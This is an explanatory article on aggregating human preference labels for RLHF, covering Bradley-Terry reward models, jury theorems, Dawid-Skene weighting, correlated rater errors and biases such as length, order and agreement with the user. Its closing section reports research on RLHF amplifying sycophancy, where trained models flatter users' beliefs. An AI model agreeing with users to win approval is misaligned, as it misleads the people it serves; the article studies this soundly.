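# Combining human preference labels: random selection, hidden votes, escalation, and the problem of shared rater bias

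## Preference labels, the people who give them, and the schemes that combine them

Companies that build language models train them partly on preference labels, records of which of two answers to a prompt a person judged better. The people who give these labels, called raters, often work for contractors, and a single dataset may hold tens of thousands of comparisons. Raters get tired, misread things and disagree about what makes an answer good, and sometimes most of them share the same bias. Schemes that try to get a better result by combining multiple raters' judgements include majority votes, random draws of raters, votes that stay sealed until everyone has voted, payment for agreeing with other raters, and larger panels for disputed cases.

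Much of what researchers know about these schemes comes from other settings. Theorists studying juries worked out when a majority beats a single judge, crowdsourcing researchers tested payment rules, and blockchain projects built courts whose jurors never meet. Those findings apply to preference labels only as far as the settings are similar. Jurors in a blockchain court mostly decide what happened or whether someone kept to an agreement, while a rater often has to answer a question on which reasonable people differ.

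### From one comparison to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference labels to train a language model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters rank possible answers. If several raters ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings by a rule such as majority vote. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores any answer, so that the preferred answers score higher. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels.

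The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) includes two answers to a user who asks how to sleep better. Answer A says in one sentence to keep a regular bedtime, avoid caffeine late in the day, and make the bedroom quiet and dark. Answer B covers much of the same ground at several times the length, with headings, numbered steps for tonight, and a list of daily habits. The rater marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which does not allow a tie, and then reduced each mark to a choice between A and B for training. Suppose the rater chooses B.

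The standard reward model turns this choice into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. If the answers have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score does not change the probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.4. The difference in B's favour is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that a rater will prefer B. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose B and 1.31 if the rater chose A, so a surprising label moves the scores more than an expected one.

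That last property makes the reward model itself an aggregation rule. It combines labels across comparisons, in effect as a vote, even where no two raters saw the same pair. Suppose there are thousands of comparisons like the sleep example, each with one label, and raters chose the longer answer in 70% of them. The upward and downward pushes balance when the predicted probability is also 70%, which happens at a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The reward model has no record of why raters chose the longer answer. If better advice and tidier headings always came together in the data, either reason would produce the same 0.85.

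### How many raters judge a comparison, and how often they agree

One label per comparison appears to be the norm. *ResponseRank* (2025) took MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels on every pair of answers, and kept one of the four at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Large companies' practices are harder to establish. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. The mix of human labels and labels from model judges used for the latest models is also unknown.

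The better-documented datasets use small panels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each comparison. Each rater chose a nonzero whole number from −3 to 3 and wrote a sentence or two of justification.

How often raters agree depends heavily on who is counting and at what stage. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human raters on 300 randomly selected samples came close to 80%, which the paper sets against a range of 60 to 75%. Other researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by luck:

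kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two raters who each pick the first answer half the time would agree on half the pairs by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. Weighted kappa, common for graded scales, counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more heavily than a difference of one step.

Published figures on that weighted measure range from poor to excellent. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset that also had three to five raters per pair. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference and 0.878 for the preference labels of its predecessor.

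Most of that gap probably comes from filtering. The NVIDIA team kept only the three labels that agreed best on each comparison, and discarded the comparison if those three lay more than two points apart. This rule raises measured agreement even when raters choose at random. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three of the coins must match, so the best-agreeing three would show perfect agreement. The NVIDIA scale has six steps instead of two, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues credit the high figure partly to the filtering, along with stricter recruitment and quality control.

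Filtering raters has a similar effect. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks, which included removing the labels of people who consistently disagreed with others. This check removes the labels of careless raters, but it would also remove those of a careful rater who resisted a bias the others shared.

### What would make a label correct

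Saying that a rater made an error requires some idea of what the right label would have been. Coyne argues that developers rarely spell this out, and distinguishes three roles a rater can play.

Under the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. The correct label is the one the designers would have given. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in 2022, an early and influential use of RLHF on language models, fits this description because the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the raters love bulleted lists and the designers do not, the raters are wrong and the designers may overrule them. There is no error by this standard if the designers share the raters' taste, regardless of what users would have liked.

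Under the evidence model, raters' judgements give the designers a reason to believe something they did not already know, such as that an answer is false or harmful. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work under this model. Its researchers "let our crowdworkers interpret" helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", and did not filter people by how well they agreed. A shared bias is damaging under this model because the case for trusting many raters over one, which goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, depends on their not all making the same mistake.

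Coyne's evidence model has a second branch, though, in which the fact at issue is what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A leaning shared by the whole community is then part of the answer, so the raters' leanings are errors only where they differ from the community's.

The authority model goes further by giving raters some standing to decide how the system should behave because of who they are. Their decision does not have to match any prior fact. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". If the public prefers warm, chatty answers, a panel of the public that votes for them has done its job, and "correcting" the vote would overrule it. For raters to have this authority, Coyne says they must be a random or representative selection of the population, the designers probably have to consent to being bound, and a vote on what counts as harmful must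 still express a reasonable view of harm. Few existing datasets meet even the first condition. NVIDIA's raters came from many countries, but the company's contractors chose raters for the science, programming and multilingual tasks for their degrees, work experience or language skills, which makes sense for gathering evidence but gives those raters no claim to represent anyone.

Whether a leaning that raters share is a bias depends on what the developer meant to measure, and so does the right way to combine their labels. Agreement between raters is a sensible check if there is one answer to converge on, but makes little sense if the public is divided. A majority vote suits a question of fact, while recording the share on each side is better for learning what a community thinks.

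One label cannot supply that share, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) derives the size of the error. If a fraction p of a population prefers answer A and a developer draws k raters at random, the mean squared difference between the panel's share and the true share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). For an evenly split population, the typical error is 50 percentage points with one rater, 25 with four and 5 with a hundred.

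Real projects mix the three roles, often by accident. Under InstructGPT's instructions, raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to be about company policy, their own sense of the words, or community standards. He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement between raters.

### Random error, honest disagreement and shared bias

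Even after the developer has decided what the labels should measure, labels can differ from one another, or from the right answer, for different reasons.

Some of the variation in preference labels is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored answers to ordinary and safety-related questions. It reports that the typical rater routinely gave closely similar items scores at least 15 points apart. The items were not identical, so some of those gaps may reflect real differences, but scoring nearly the same thing high in one place and low in another is a reasonable example of random error.

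This kind of error does fairly little harm. If 90% of raters would choose answer B with full attention, and everyone mistakenly picks the other answer one time in ten, 82% will choose B. The Bradley-Terry score difference falls from about 2.2 to 1.5, but B still ranks higher. More labels on the same comparison or similar ones average out the slips.

Collecting more labels does not remove honest disagreement between raters. Lambert gives the example of two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress first and suggests a single practice run. Two attentive raters can disagree about which reply is better, and still differ if asked again a week later, because they want different things from an assistant. Asking a hundred more people will measure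 the split more precisely, but a reward model that gives each answer one score still has to rank one reply above the other.

Raters share a bias when many of them favour an answer for a reason unrelated to the label's purpose. In the example of the two answers about sleep, suppose the developer wants to know which advice is sounder. The long answer contains a piece of bad advice, but most raters still choose it because its headings and numbered steps look thorough. Length and layout are then cues, visible features that trigger the bias. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting and a taste for flattery among the known hazards of preference data.

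Agreement rates cannot show whether raters share a bias. Assume that each comparison has a right answer, that every rater finds it with probability q, and that errors are independent, so that once the right answer is known, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 80% of the time, q could be about 89% or about 11%. Raters who are wrong 89% of the time, for example because they follow the same misleading cue, agree as often as raters who are right 89% of the time. Model judges present a similar problem. In *TaP* they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but that figure alone cannot distinguish better judgement from a shared habit. Adding raters with the same bias makes the problem worse, because the wrong answer then wins by a more convincing majority.

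### Kleros, UMA and current practice

Two blockchain systems already run several of the combining schemes with real money at stake. Neither handles preference labels.

*Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes a private court for disputes over online contracts, such as one between a freelance programmer and an unhappy client. Prospective jurors deposit tokens in a court that suits their skills, and the system draws jurors at random, with chances in proportion to the deposit. The deposit stops anyone from gaining votes by opening many accounts, but it also means that a rich juror can hold several votes in the same case. Each juror studies the evidence and posts a cryptographic fingerprint of the vote, which fixes the vote without showing it. When voting closes, the jurors reveal their votes, and the option with the most votes wins. A party who dislikes the result can pay for an appeal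 to a new panel of twice as many jurors plus one, so a case that starts with three jurors goes to seven, then fifteen, then thirty-one. The system settles payments only after the last appeal. Jurors in every round who voted against the final outcome lose part of their deposit to those in the same round who voted for it. If the final outcome matches the vote of a lone dissenter in an earlier round, that juror collects everything the others in that round lost. No one checks the verdict against an outside source of truth.

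UMA supplies answers to blockchain applications that need facts about the outside world, including the prediction market Polymarket. It assumes that most claims are uncontroversial, so it treats a proposed answer as verified unless somebody else disputes it within a set period, usually between two hours and two days. Only disputed claims go to a vote. Everyone who has deposited UMA's token may vote, with no random selection, and UMA weights each vote by the size of the deposit. According to UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025), voters have 24 hours to submit sealed votes and another 24 hours to open them, a procedure called commit-reveal. According to *DVM 2.0*, the documentation of the voting system, UMA requires a minimum turnout of 5 million tokens and the same answer from 65% of all deposited tokens. A vote that misses either threshold moves to the next round. Voters lose 0.1%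 of their deposit for a wrong or missed vote, which goes to the voters on the winning side. The company advertises that 98.2% of some 55,000 outcomes went through without a dispute, but this figure doesn't measure how often the answers were right.

There is no public record of an AI developer using commit-reveal votes or juror-style appeals for preference labels, but a company could well use something of the kind without publishing it. Lambert calls the collection of preference data "one of the most opaque pieces of the pipeline". Published projects have rough counterparts to both methods. Wang and colleagues asked each rater to label independently, which has the same aim as a sealed vote but uses no cryptography. They dropped comparisons on which their raters disagreed badly, whereas Kleros would allow an appeal to a bigger panel. OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions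 about edge cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic kept a similar channel, so hard cases went to the designers themselves. This fits the extension model well enough, but Coyne objects to it in Anthropic's case because it mixes the designers' judgement into evidence that was supposed to be independent.

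## Majority votes and reliability weights under independent and shared errors

A developer with several preference labels on one comparison can take a majority vote or give more weight to the raters who seem more reliable. The mathematics of both methods comes from the study of juries, medical records and crowdsourcing, and it assumes that every question has a right answer. It therefore applies to preference labels when raters stand in for the designers or supply evidence about some fact, but not when their votes are meant to decide what the model should do.

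### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first such result in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is right and that an odd number of raters, n, vote on which one it is. Each rater is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

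where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* distinguishes two conclusions that follow from these assumptions: larger panels are more reliable than smaller ones, and reliability approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three raters and 94.2% with five. If each rater is right only 60% of the time, those figures fall to 64.8% and 68.3%, and reaching 98% takes about a hundred raters.

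As a panel grows, the share of correct votes approaches p by the law of large numbers. Because p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1. Each addition of two raters to an existing panel also makes a correct majority more likely. The new raters can change the result only if a single vote separated the two sides and both vote with the minority. Such a change is p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a correct one, or four times as likely when p = 0.8.

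When p is below one half, the same reasoning shows that every enlargement of the group makes the majority less accurate. If each rater is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three raters and about 2% of the time with 101.

A majority vote also magnifies a slight preference on comparisons where neither answer is better. Suppose raters shown two equally good answers choose the longer one 55% of the time. The majority of a three-person panel chooses it 57% of the time, the majority of a 25-person panel 69%, and the majority of a 101-person panel 84%. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the individual labels would give the longer answer an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A model fitted to the majority labels of the 25-person panels would give it an advantage of 0.82, about four times as much.

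*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in crowdsourced labels that favour one social group over another. When all annotators lean the same way, the paper's upper bound on the gap between the groups grows with the square root of the number of annotators. The paper calls majority voting in small crowds "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". A growing upper bound doesn't prove that the gap itself will grow, but the arithmetic above shows that it can.

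### Weighting raters by their accuracy

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no rule beats a simple majority if raters are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Raters are rarely equally accurate, though, and when they aren't, a simple majority can be less accurate than the best rater alone. For example, if one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

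If errors are independent, the best rule gives each rater the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with more total weight behind it, assuming again that neither answer was likelier at the outset. A 90% rater gets a weight of 2.20 and a 60% rater gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second but not six. Someone who tosses a coin gets zero. A rater who is right only 20% of the time gets −1.39, because a vote from this person is a good reason to choose the other answer.

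To use these weights, a developer has to know how accurate each rater is. Dawid and Skene proposed a way of estimating this from the votes alone in 1979, for the problem of recovering patients' true responses from recorded answers. Crowdsourcing researchers later took it up. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, used it in roughly these steps:

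1. Guess the right label for each item from the labels that the annotators gave.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The full method keeps probabilities instead of firm guesses, and gives each rater a table of error rates instead of one accuracy figure. Write θ_m(j | k) for the probability that rater m gives label j when the right label is k, and π_k for the overall frequency of k. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives step 3 in this form:

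P(right label is k, given the votes) ∝ π_k × θ_1(z_1 | k) × θ_2(z_2 | k) × … × θ_M(z_M | k),

where z_m is the label that rater m gave. Step 2 then sets θ_m(j | k) to the share of items with right label k on which rater m gave j, counting each item by its current probability of being a k.

The multiplication in that formula is valid only if raters' errors are independent given the correct label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the method's key assumption and calls the model simplified but very useful in practice.

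Weighting raters by reliability can improve accuracy considerably when few raters are unreliable. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial, meaning that they were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, majority voting was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.2%. With seven labels, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. Replacing the two adversarial annotators with mediocre ones cut Dawid-Skene's advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 points, while making error rates depend on the true class widened it. Neither variant tested a cue that misleads most annotators on the same items, and the labels were for product names, not preferences.

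### How reliability weights can favour a biased majority

In a constructed example, five raters share 1,000 comparisons. Two careful raters always choose the better answer, and the other three always choose the longer one, which is better in 600 comparisons and worse in 400. Three raters judge each comparison, with the work split equally among all possible trios. A simple majority is right on the 600 comparisons where all raters agree and on the 120 of the other 400 where both careful raters are in the trio, for an overall accuracy of 72%.

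Dawid-Skene can start from those majority labels. Judged against them, a rater who follows length looks 93% accurate and a careful rater looks 80% accurate. If, for simplicity, each rater has a single accuracy figure, their weights are 2.64 and 1.39 respectively. When two careful raters oppose one who follows length, their combined weight of 2.77 slightly exceeds the other rater's 2.64, and the estimated probability that the longer answer is right is 47%.

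This near-tie lowers the careful raters' estimated accuracy in the next round, because the method now treats their votes on those comparisons as almost as likely to be wrong as right. Their weight drops to 0.89, while the weight of the three length-followers rises to 3.13. The method's estimated probability that the longer answer is right rises to 79%, and a round later to 95%. The method eventually rates the length-followers as close to 100% accurate and the careful raters as 60% accurate, which is the reverse of the truth. Its labels are right 60% of the time, twelve percentage points less often than those of the majority vote it started from.

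A better starting guess would not fully solve this. Dawid-Skene looks for the error rates that make the recorded votes most probable. The two groups disagree on 400 comparisons, so it has to rate one group as unreliable. Because it assumes that raters err independently, the votes are more probable if two raters are unreliable than if three are. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) cites a 2019 proof that maximum-likelihood solutions of this kind fail when annotators are strongly correlated.

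Dawid-Skene can also do worse than a majority vote when raters share no bias. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item and two groups of workers, where one group is expert on the first type but knows nothing about the second. In this case, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially, while Dawid-Skene's error cannot fall faster than a power of the number of items. This is probably because Dawid-Skene gives each worker a single set of error rates, which averages over both types. The same problem could arise with preference labels if one rater is good at checking code and another at judging tone.

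Discarding raters who consistently disagree with the rest, as the HelpSteer2 team did, applies the same reasoning more bluntly by giving them zero weight.

### Correlation and the effective number of raters

Shared influences make a panel's vote less precise even when they never mislead it. Let p be the raters' average accuracy, and let r be the correlation between any two raters' correctness across comparisons. If r is the same for every pair, the share of correct votes on a panel of n has variance

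p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With independent raters the factor in square brackets would be 1. The effective number of raters is the size of an independent panel with the same variance, so

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, derives this formula and its limit of 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten independent raters. Five raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, fifty to 8.5, and a thousand to 9.9.

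The loss matters just as much to a developer who wants to measure how opinions divide. If a hundred raters' choices have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all went through the same training session, the typical error in measuring an even split rises from 5 percentage points to about 16.5.

The effective number describes how stable the vote share is, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an extreme example in which a bare majority of jurors is right on every question, but its membership changes at random. In a panel of five, each juror is then right 60% of the time and the majority is always right. If five jurors with the same accuracy voted independently, their majority would be right 68.3% of the time.

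The correlation in that example is negative, but preference raters who see the same text and have the same habits are more likely to have positively correlated errors. Positive correlation alone does not determine how accurate a jury is. Kaniovski (2008) proves a theorem in which it makes a jury less accurate, and in which adding jurors can reduce accuracy up to a certain jury size and increase it beyond that. He also finds a family of cases in which correlation does not affect accuracy.

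### The error floor

What decides whether a very large panel gets things right is how accurate its members are under each set of circumstances that they share. Let S stand for everything about a comparison that affects all the raters at once, such as a misleading cue, an ambiguous instruction or a missing piece of evidence. Given S, the raters err independently, and each is right with probability p(S). Aksu's theorem requires that p(S) is never exactly one half, and states that

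the probability that the majority is wrong → P(p(S) < 1/2) as n → ∞.

To prove this, we hold S fixed, which makes the votes independent. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes then approaches p(S) as the panel grows, so a very large panel is right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. Its error rate over all comparisons is therefore the proportion on which the typical rater is right less than half the time. Adding more raters of the same kind cannot lower this error floor.

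The idea predates the preprint, since Ladha studied juries with correlated votes in the early 1990s. Dietrich and Spiekermann list his 1993 theorem among those that treat jurors as interchangeable instead of independent and no longer conclude that a growing jury's accuracy approaches certainty. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List point out that jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, so an innocent person's hair blown to the crime scene would mislead all of them. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent, the first ten would not change the observer's expectation about the eleventh. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability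 that the evidence is not misleading.

Preference raters are in a similar position, since they all read the same two answers, but their mistakes can come from a different source. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, so the error floor in their model comes from the evidence itself. In the example of the two answers about sleep, the bad advice is visible in the text, and raters miss it because the layout impresses them. Better raters could lower the error floor here without new evidence. But if the answer cites a study that the raters cannot look up, even ideal raters could be misled.

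Dietrich and Spiekermann use this to explain why the two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem are so hard to satisfy together. Averaged over all questions, people may well be right more often than wrong, but their errors are not independent, because whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the others. If we fix the question and all its misleading features, the errors may be independent, but on some questions people are not more likely to be right than wrong.

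In a model of opinion leaders, dependence between voters does not by itself keep the majority's error rate above zero as the electorate grows. Suppose each voter's own judgement is right 80% of the time, but with some fixed probability the voter instead copies a leader, who is also right 80% of the time. If voters copy the leader 30% of the time, they are still right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong, so a large enough electorate gets the answer right. If they copy half the time, their accuracy when the leader is wrong falls to 40%, and a very large electorate is wrong whenever the leader is, which is on one question in five. The threshold is copying 37.5% of the time, at which voters are right exactly half the time when the leader is wrong.

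*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a minimum loss for committees of AI agents that no voting threshold can remove. Changing the share of votes needed for a decision reduces one type of error but increases another.

### A panel that gets better and then worse

Suppose each rater is right with probability 0.8 on 80% of comparisons. On the other 20%, a misleading cue lowers that probability to 0.4. Raters do not influence one another, so their errors are independent once the type of comparison is fixed. Condorcet's formula gives the majority's accuracy on each type, and the last column is the weighted average of the two.

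| Raters | Ordinary comparisons | Misleading comparisons | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 83.0% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2.1% | 80.4% |

Accuracy peaks at 13 raters and then falls towards 80%. At first, extra raters correct many mistakes on the ordinary comparisons. With 13 raters, hardly any of those mistakes remain, but the panel still gets more than a fifth of the misleading comparisons right by luck, and adding raters reduces that share. Going from 13 raters to 15 raises overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points through the ordinary comparisons and lowers it by about 0.3 through the misleading ones.

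A single rater is wrong 28% of the time and an unlimited panel 20% of the time, so more than two thirds of the original error remains however many raters vote. One rater's errors are spread over both types of comparison, whereas a large panel's are nearly all on the misleading ones, where they all favour the same cue. Majority labels from 101 raters would therefore give a reward model fewer wrong examples than single labels would, but stronger evidence that the cue is a mark of quality.

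Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups keep getting more reliable if people have a "tendency to competence". Under this condition, an accuracy any given distance above one half must be at least as common as an accuracy the same distance below it. The example breaks this condition because accuracy is 0.4 on a fifth of comparisons and never 0.6. If a stronger cue cut accuracy to 0.2 on that fifth, the condition would hold, since 0.8 is more common than 0.2. Overall accuracy would start lower, at 68%, and rise steadily to the same limit of 80%.

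The example also shows that the effective number of raters can be a misleading guide to accuracy. The correlation between two raters' correctness is 0.127, so an unlimited panel has an effective number of about eight. Seven independent raters who are each right 72% of the time would reach a correct majority 90% of the time, but no panel in the table exceeds 84%.

The average accuracy and the correlation stay the same if raters are instead right with probability 0.88 on half of the comparisons and 0.56 on the other half. The effective number is also the same as before at every panel size. But because accuracy is now above one half on every comparison, the majority's error rate falls toward zero as the panel grows. A panel of 101 is right about 94% of the time, and a large enough panel gets as close to 100% as the developer wants. A developer who measured only the average accuracy and the correlation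 could not tell which of the two cases applied.

### Identical votes, opposite answers

Without a further assumption, no rule can reliably identify the misleading comparisons from the pattern of votes.

Suppose five raters judge a thousand comparisons, and the same four agree every time while the fifth disagrees. The four might be right every time and the fifth careless. Or the four might be swayed by formatting and wrong every time, while the fifth is right because they are the only one who reads the advice. The votes are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the votes, including majority voting and Dawid-Skene, produces the same labels in both. Every label that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so a rule that scores 90% in one scores 10% in the other.

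The same problem can arise even if we assume, reasonably, that raters are right more often than wrong overall. That assumption excludes the second world in the 80/20 example, but not in the following version. Thousands of raters divide 80 to 20 on four fifths of the comparisons and 60 to 40 on the rest. In the first world, the larger side is always right, and the 60–40 comparisons are merely hard. In the second, the larger side is wrong on those comparisons because a cue misleads people. The average rater is right 76% of the time in the first world and 72% in the second, well above chance in both. A majority vote is right on every comparison in the first world and on 80% of them in the second. A rule that reverses the 60–40 splits is right on 80% in the first world and on all of them in the second.

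Methods that estimate each item's difficulty face the same ambiguity. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* describes one such method, GLAD, which gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A 60–40 split fits a hard comparison with αβ = 0.41, on which raters are right 60% of the time, and a misleading one with αβ = −0.41, on which they are right 40% of the time, equally well. A developer could require β to be positive, but that would only assume that misleading comparisons don't exist.

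Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that people cannot remain systematically worse than chance, because anyone who became aware of it could reverse their judgements. But a contractor who labels preferences and hears only whether colleagues agreed will not become aware of a bias that the colleagues share.

To break the tie, the developer needs either to assume that raters are right more than half the time on every type of comparison or to use information besides the votes. Verified answers to even a sample of the 60–40 comparisons would show which world the developer was in. Singer and colleagues note that the best possible weighting needs such answers to estimate annotators' error rates, and that they are often unavailable. Researchers have also modeled the hidden causes of correlated errors, but these models require assumptions of their own.

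The reasons people give for their votes are another source of information. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested the use of such reasons on panels of AI agents solving problems with known answers. They selected cases where most agents were wrong and at least one was right, so a majority vote scores zero by construction. Their system finds the points where the agents' written reasoning diverges and has a model compare the arguments there. It recovered the right answer in 65% of such cases on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and in 82% on problems from the AMC math competitions. The raters' written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference are similar material, but an error in a calculation is much easier to find than an error in someone's reasons for preferring one answer to another.

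## The biases that raters share and what training does with them

The error floor of a large panel depends on how often a misleading cue makes the typical rater more likely to be wrong than right. Researchers have measured how strongly several cues sway raters, but they seldom know which answer was better, so many of their figures mix bias with sound judgement. Much of the evidence concerns model judges rather than people.

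### Length and formatting

Length often has only a small effect in human preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that people had a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, human raters favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

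The preference for longer answers can be much stronger. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that compares model judges with human raters, reports the strongest human preference for length in Hindi, where raters picked the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time. It is hard to know how much of this is bias, since a longer answer may well contain more relevant material.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) had the same problem. In its original human comparisons, the better of the two outputs was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases. Raters chose the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't just picking the longer one, but these data can't show how much length and quality each influenced their choices. Twelve raters therefore returned to make another 300 judgements, comparing the original better output with a new, longer one. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that even this reversal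 leaves some doubt, because the extra length may contain useful analysis.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between clinical answers with a separate measure of quality, the answers' scores on criteria that matter for patients' safety. The preferred answers were systematically longer, yet answers with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on the safety criteria. Length may not have caused the preference, but safety is unlikely to explain why longer answers won.

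Some model judges favour length more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers exceeded that of human raters by 11.3 points and LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 9.9, although two smaller models favoured long answers slightly less than humans did. When human raters called a comparison a tie and the model judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This is cleaner evidence of bias than the Hindi figure, because a judge with no length bias should choose the longer of two equally good answers about half the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines model judges' rankings of answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. In longer medical conversations, the difference reached three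 places.

The effect of formatting is harder to isolate because headings and lists usually make an answer longer, so a measured preference for length may include some preference for formatting. Lambert considers both preferences easier to detect and correct in training than a preference for flattery, which raters already have and developers rarely think to mention in their instructions.

### Order of presentation

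In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and that nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Order seems to matter less when people compare written answers. The human raters in *Cheems* showed no significant preference for either position, while GPT-4o favoured the answer that came later. The model judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. In 17.9% of relevance comparisons, they chose whichever answer came first both before and after the researchers swapped the order. They chose whichever came second both times in only 2.9%.

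Randomising the order of the answers turns position bias into random error, because neither answer benefits consistently. It does nothing about what Lambert calls prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has a disproportionate influence on the rater's choice. An answer has the same beginning in either position, so a reward model can still learn to reward particular beginnings.

### Tone and agreement with the user

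Hosking and colleagues found that people notice fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone, so raters may share a bias toward confident answers. More recently, *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that the answers people chose expressed slightly more joy and love, and marginally less anger, than the ones they rejected. This small preference for warmth is not necessarily an error, because a developer may want a warm tone for its own sake.

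Agreement with the user is a more complicated cue because it depends on the prompt. A rater could reward one answer for calling climate change a hoax and another for accepting the science, if each matched what its user had said. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities and still found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

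*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons why raters favor answers that agree with the user. A rater may find the agreeable answer more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and think the answer is right. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person always shares the user's belief. The paper offers this as a conjecture and does not test it.

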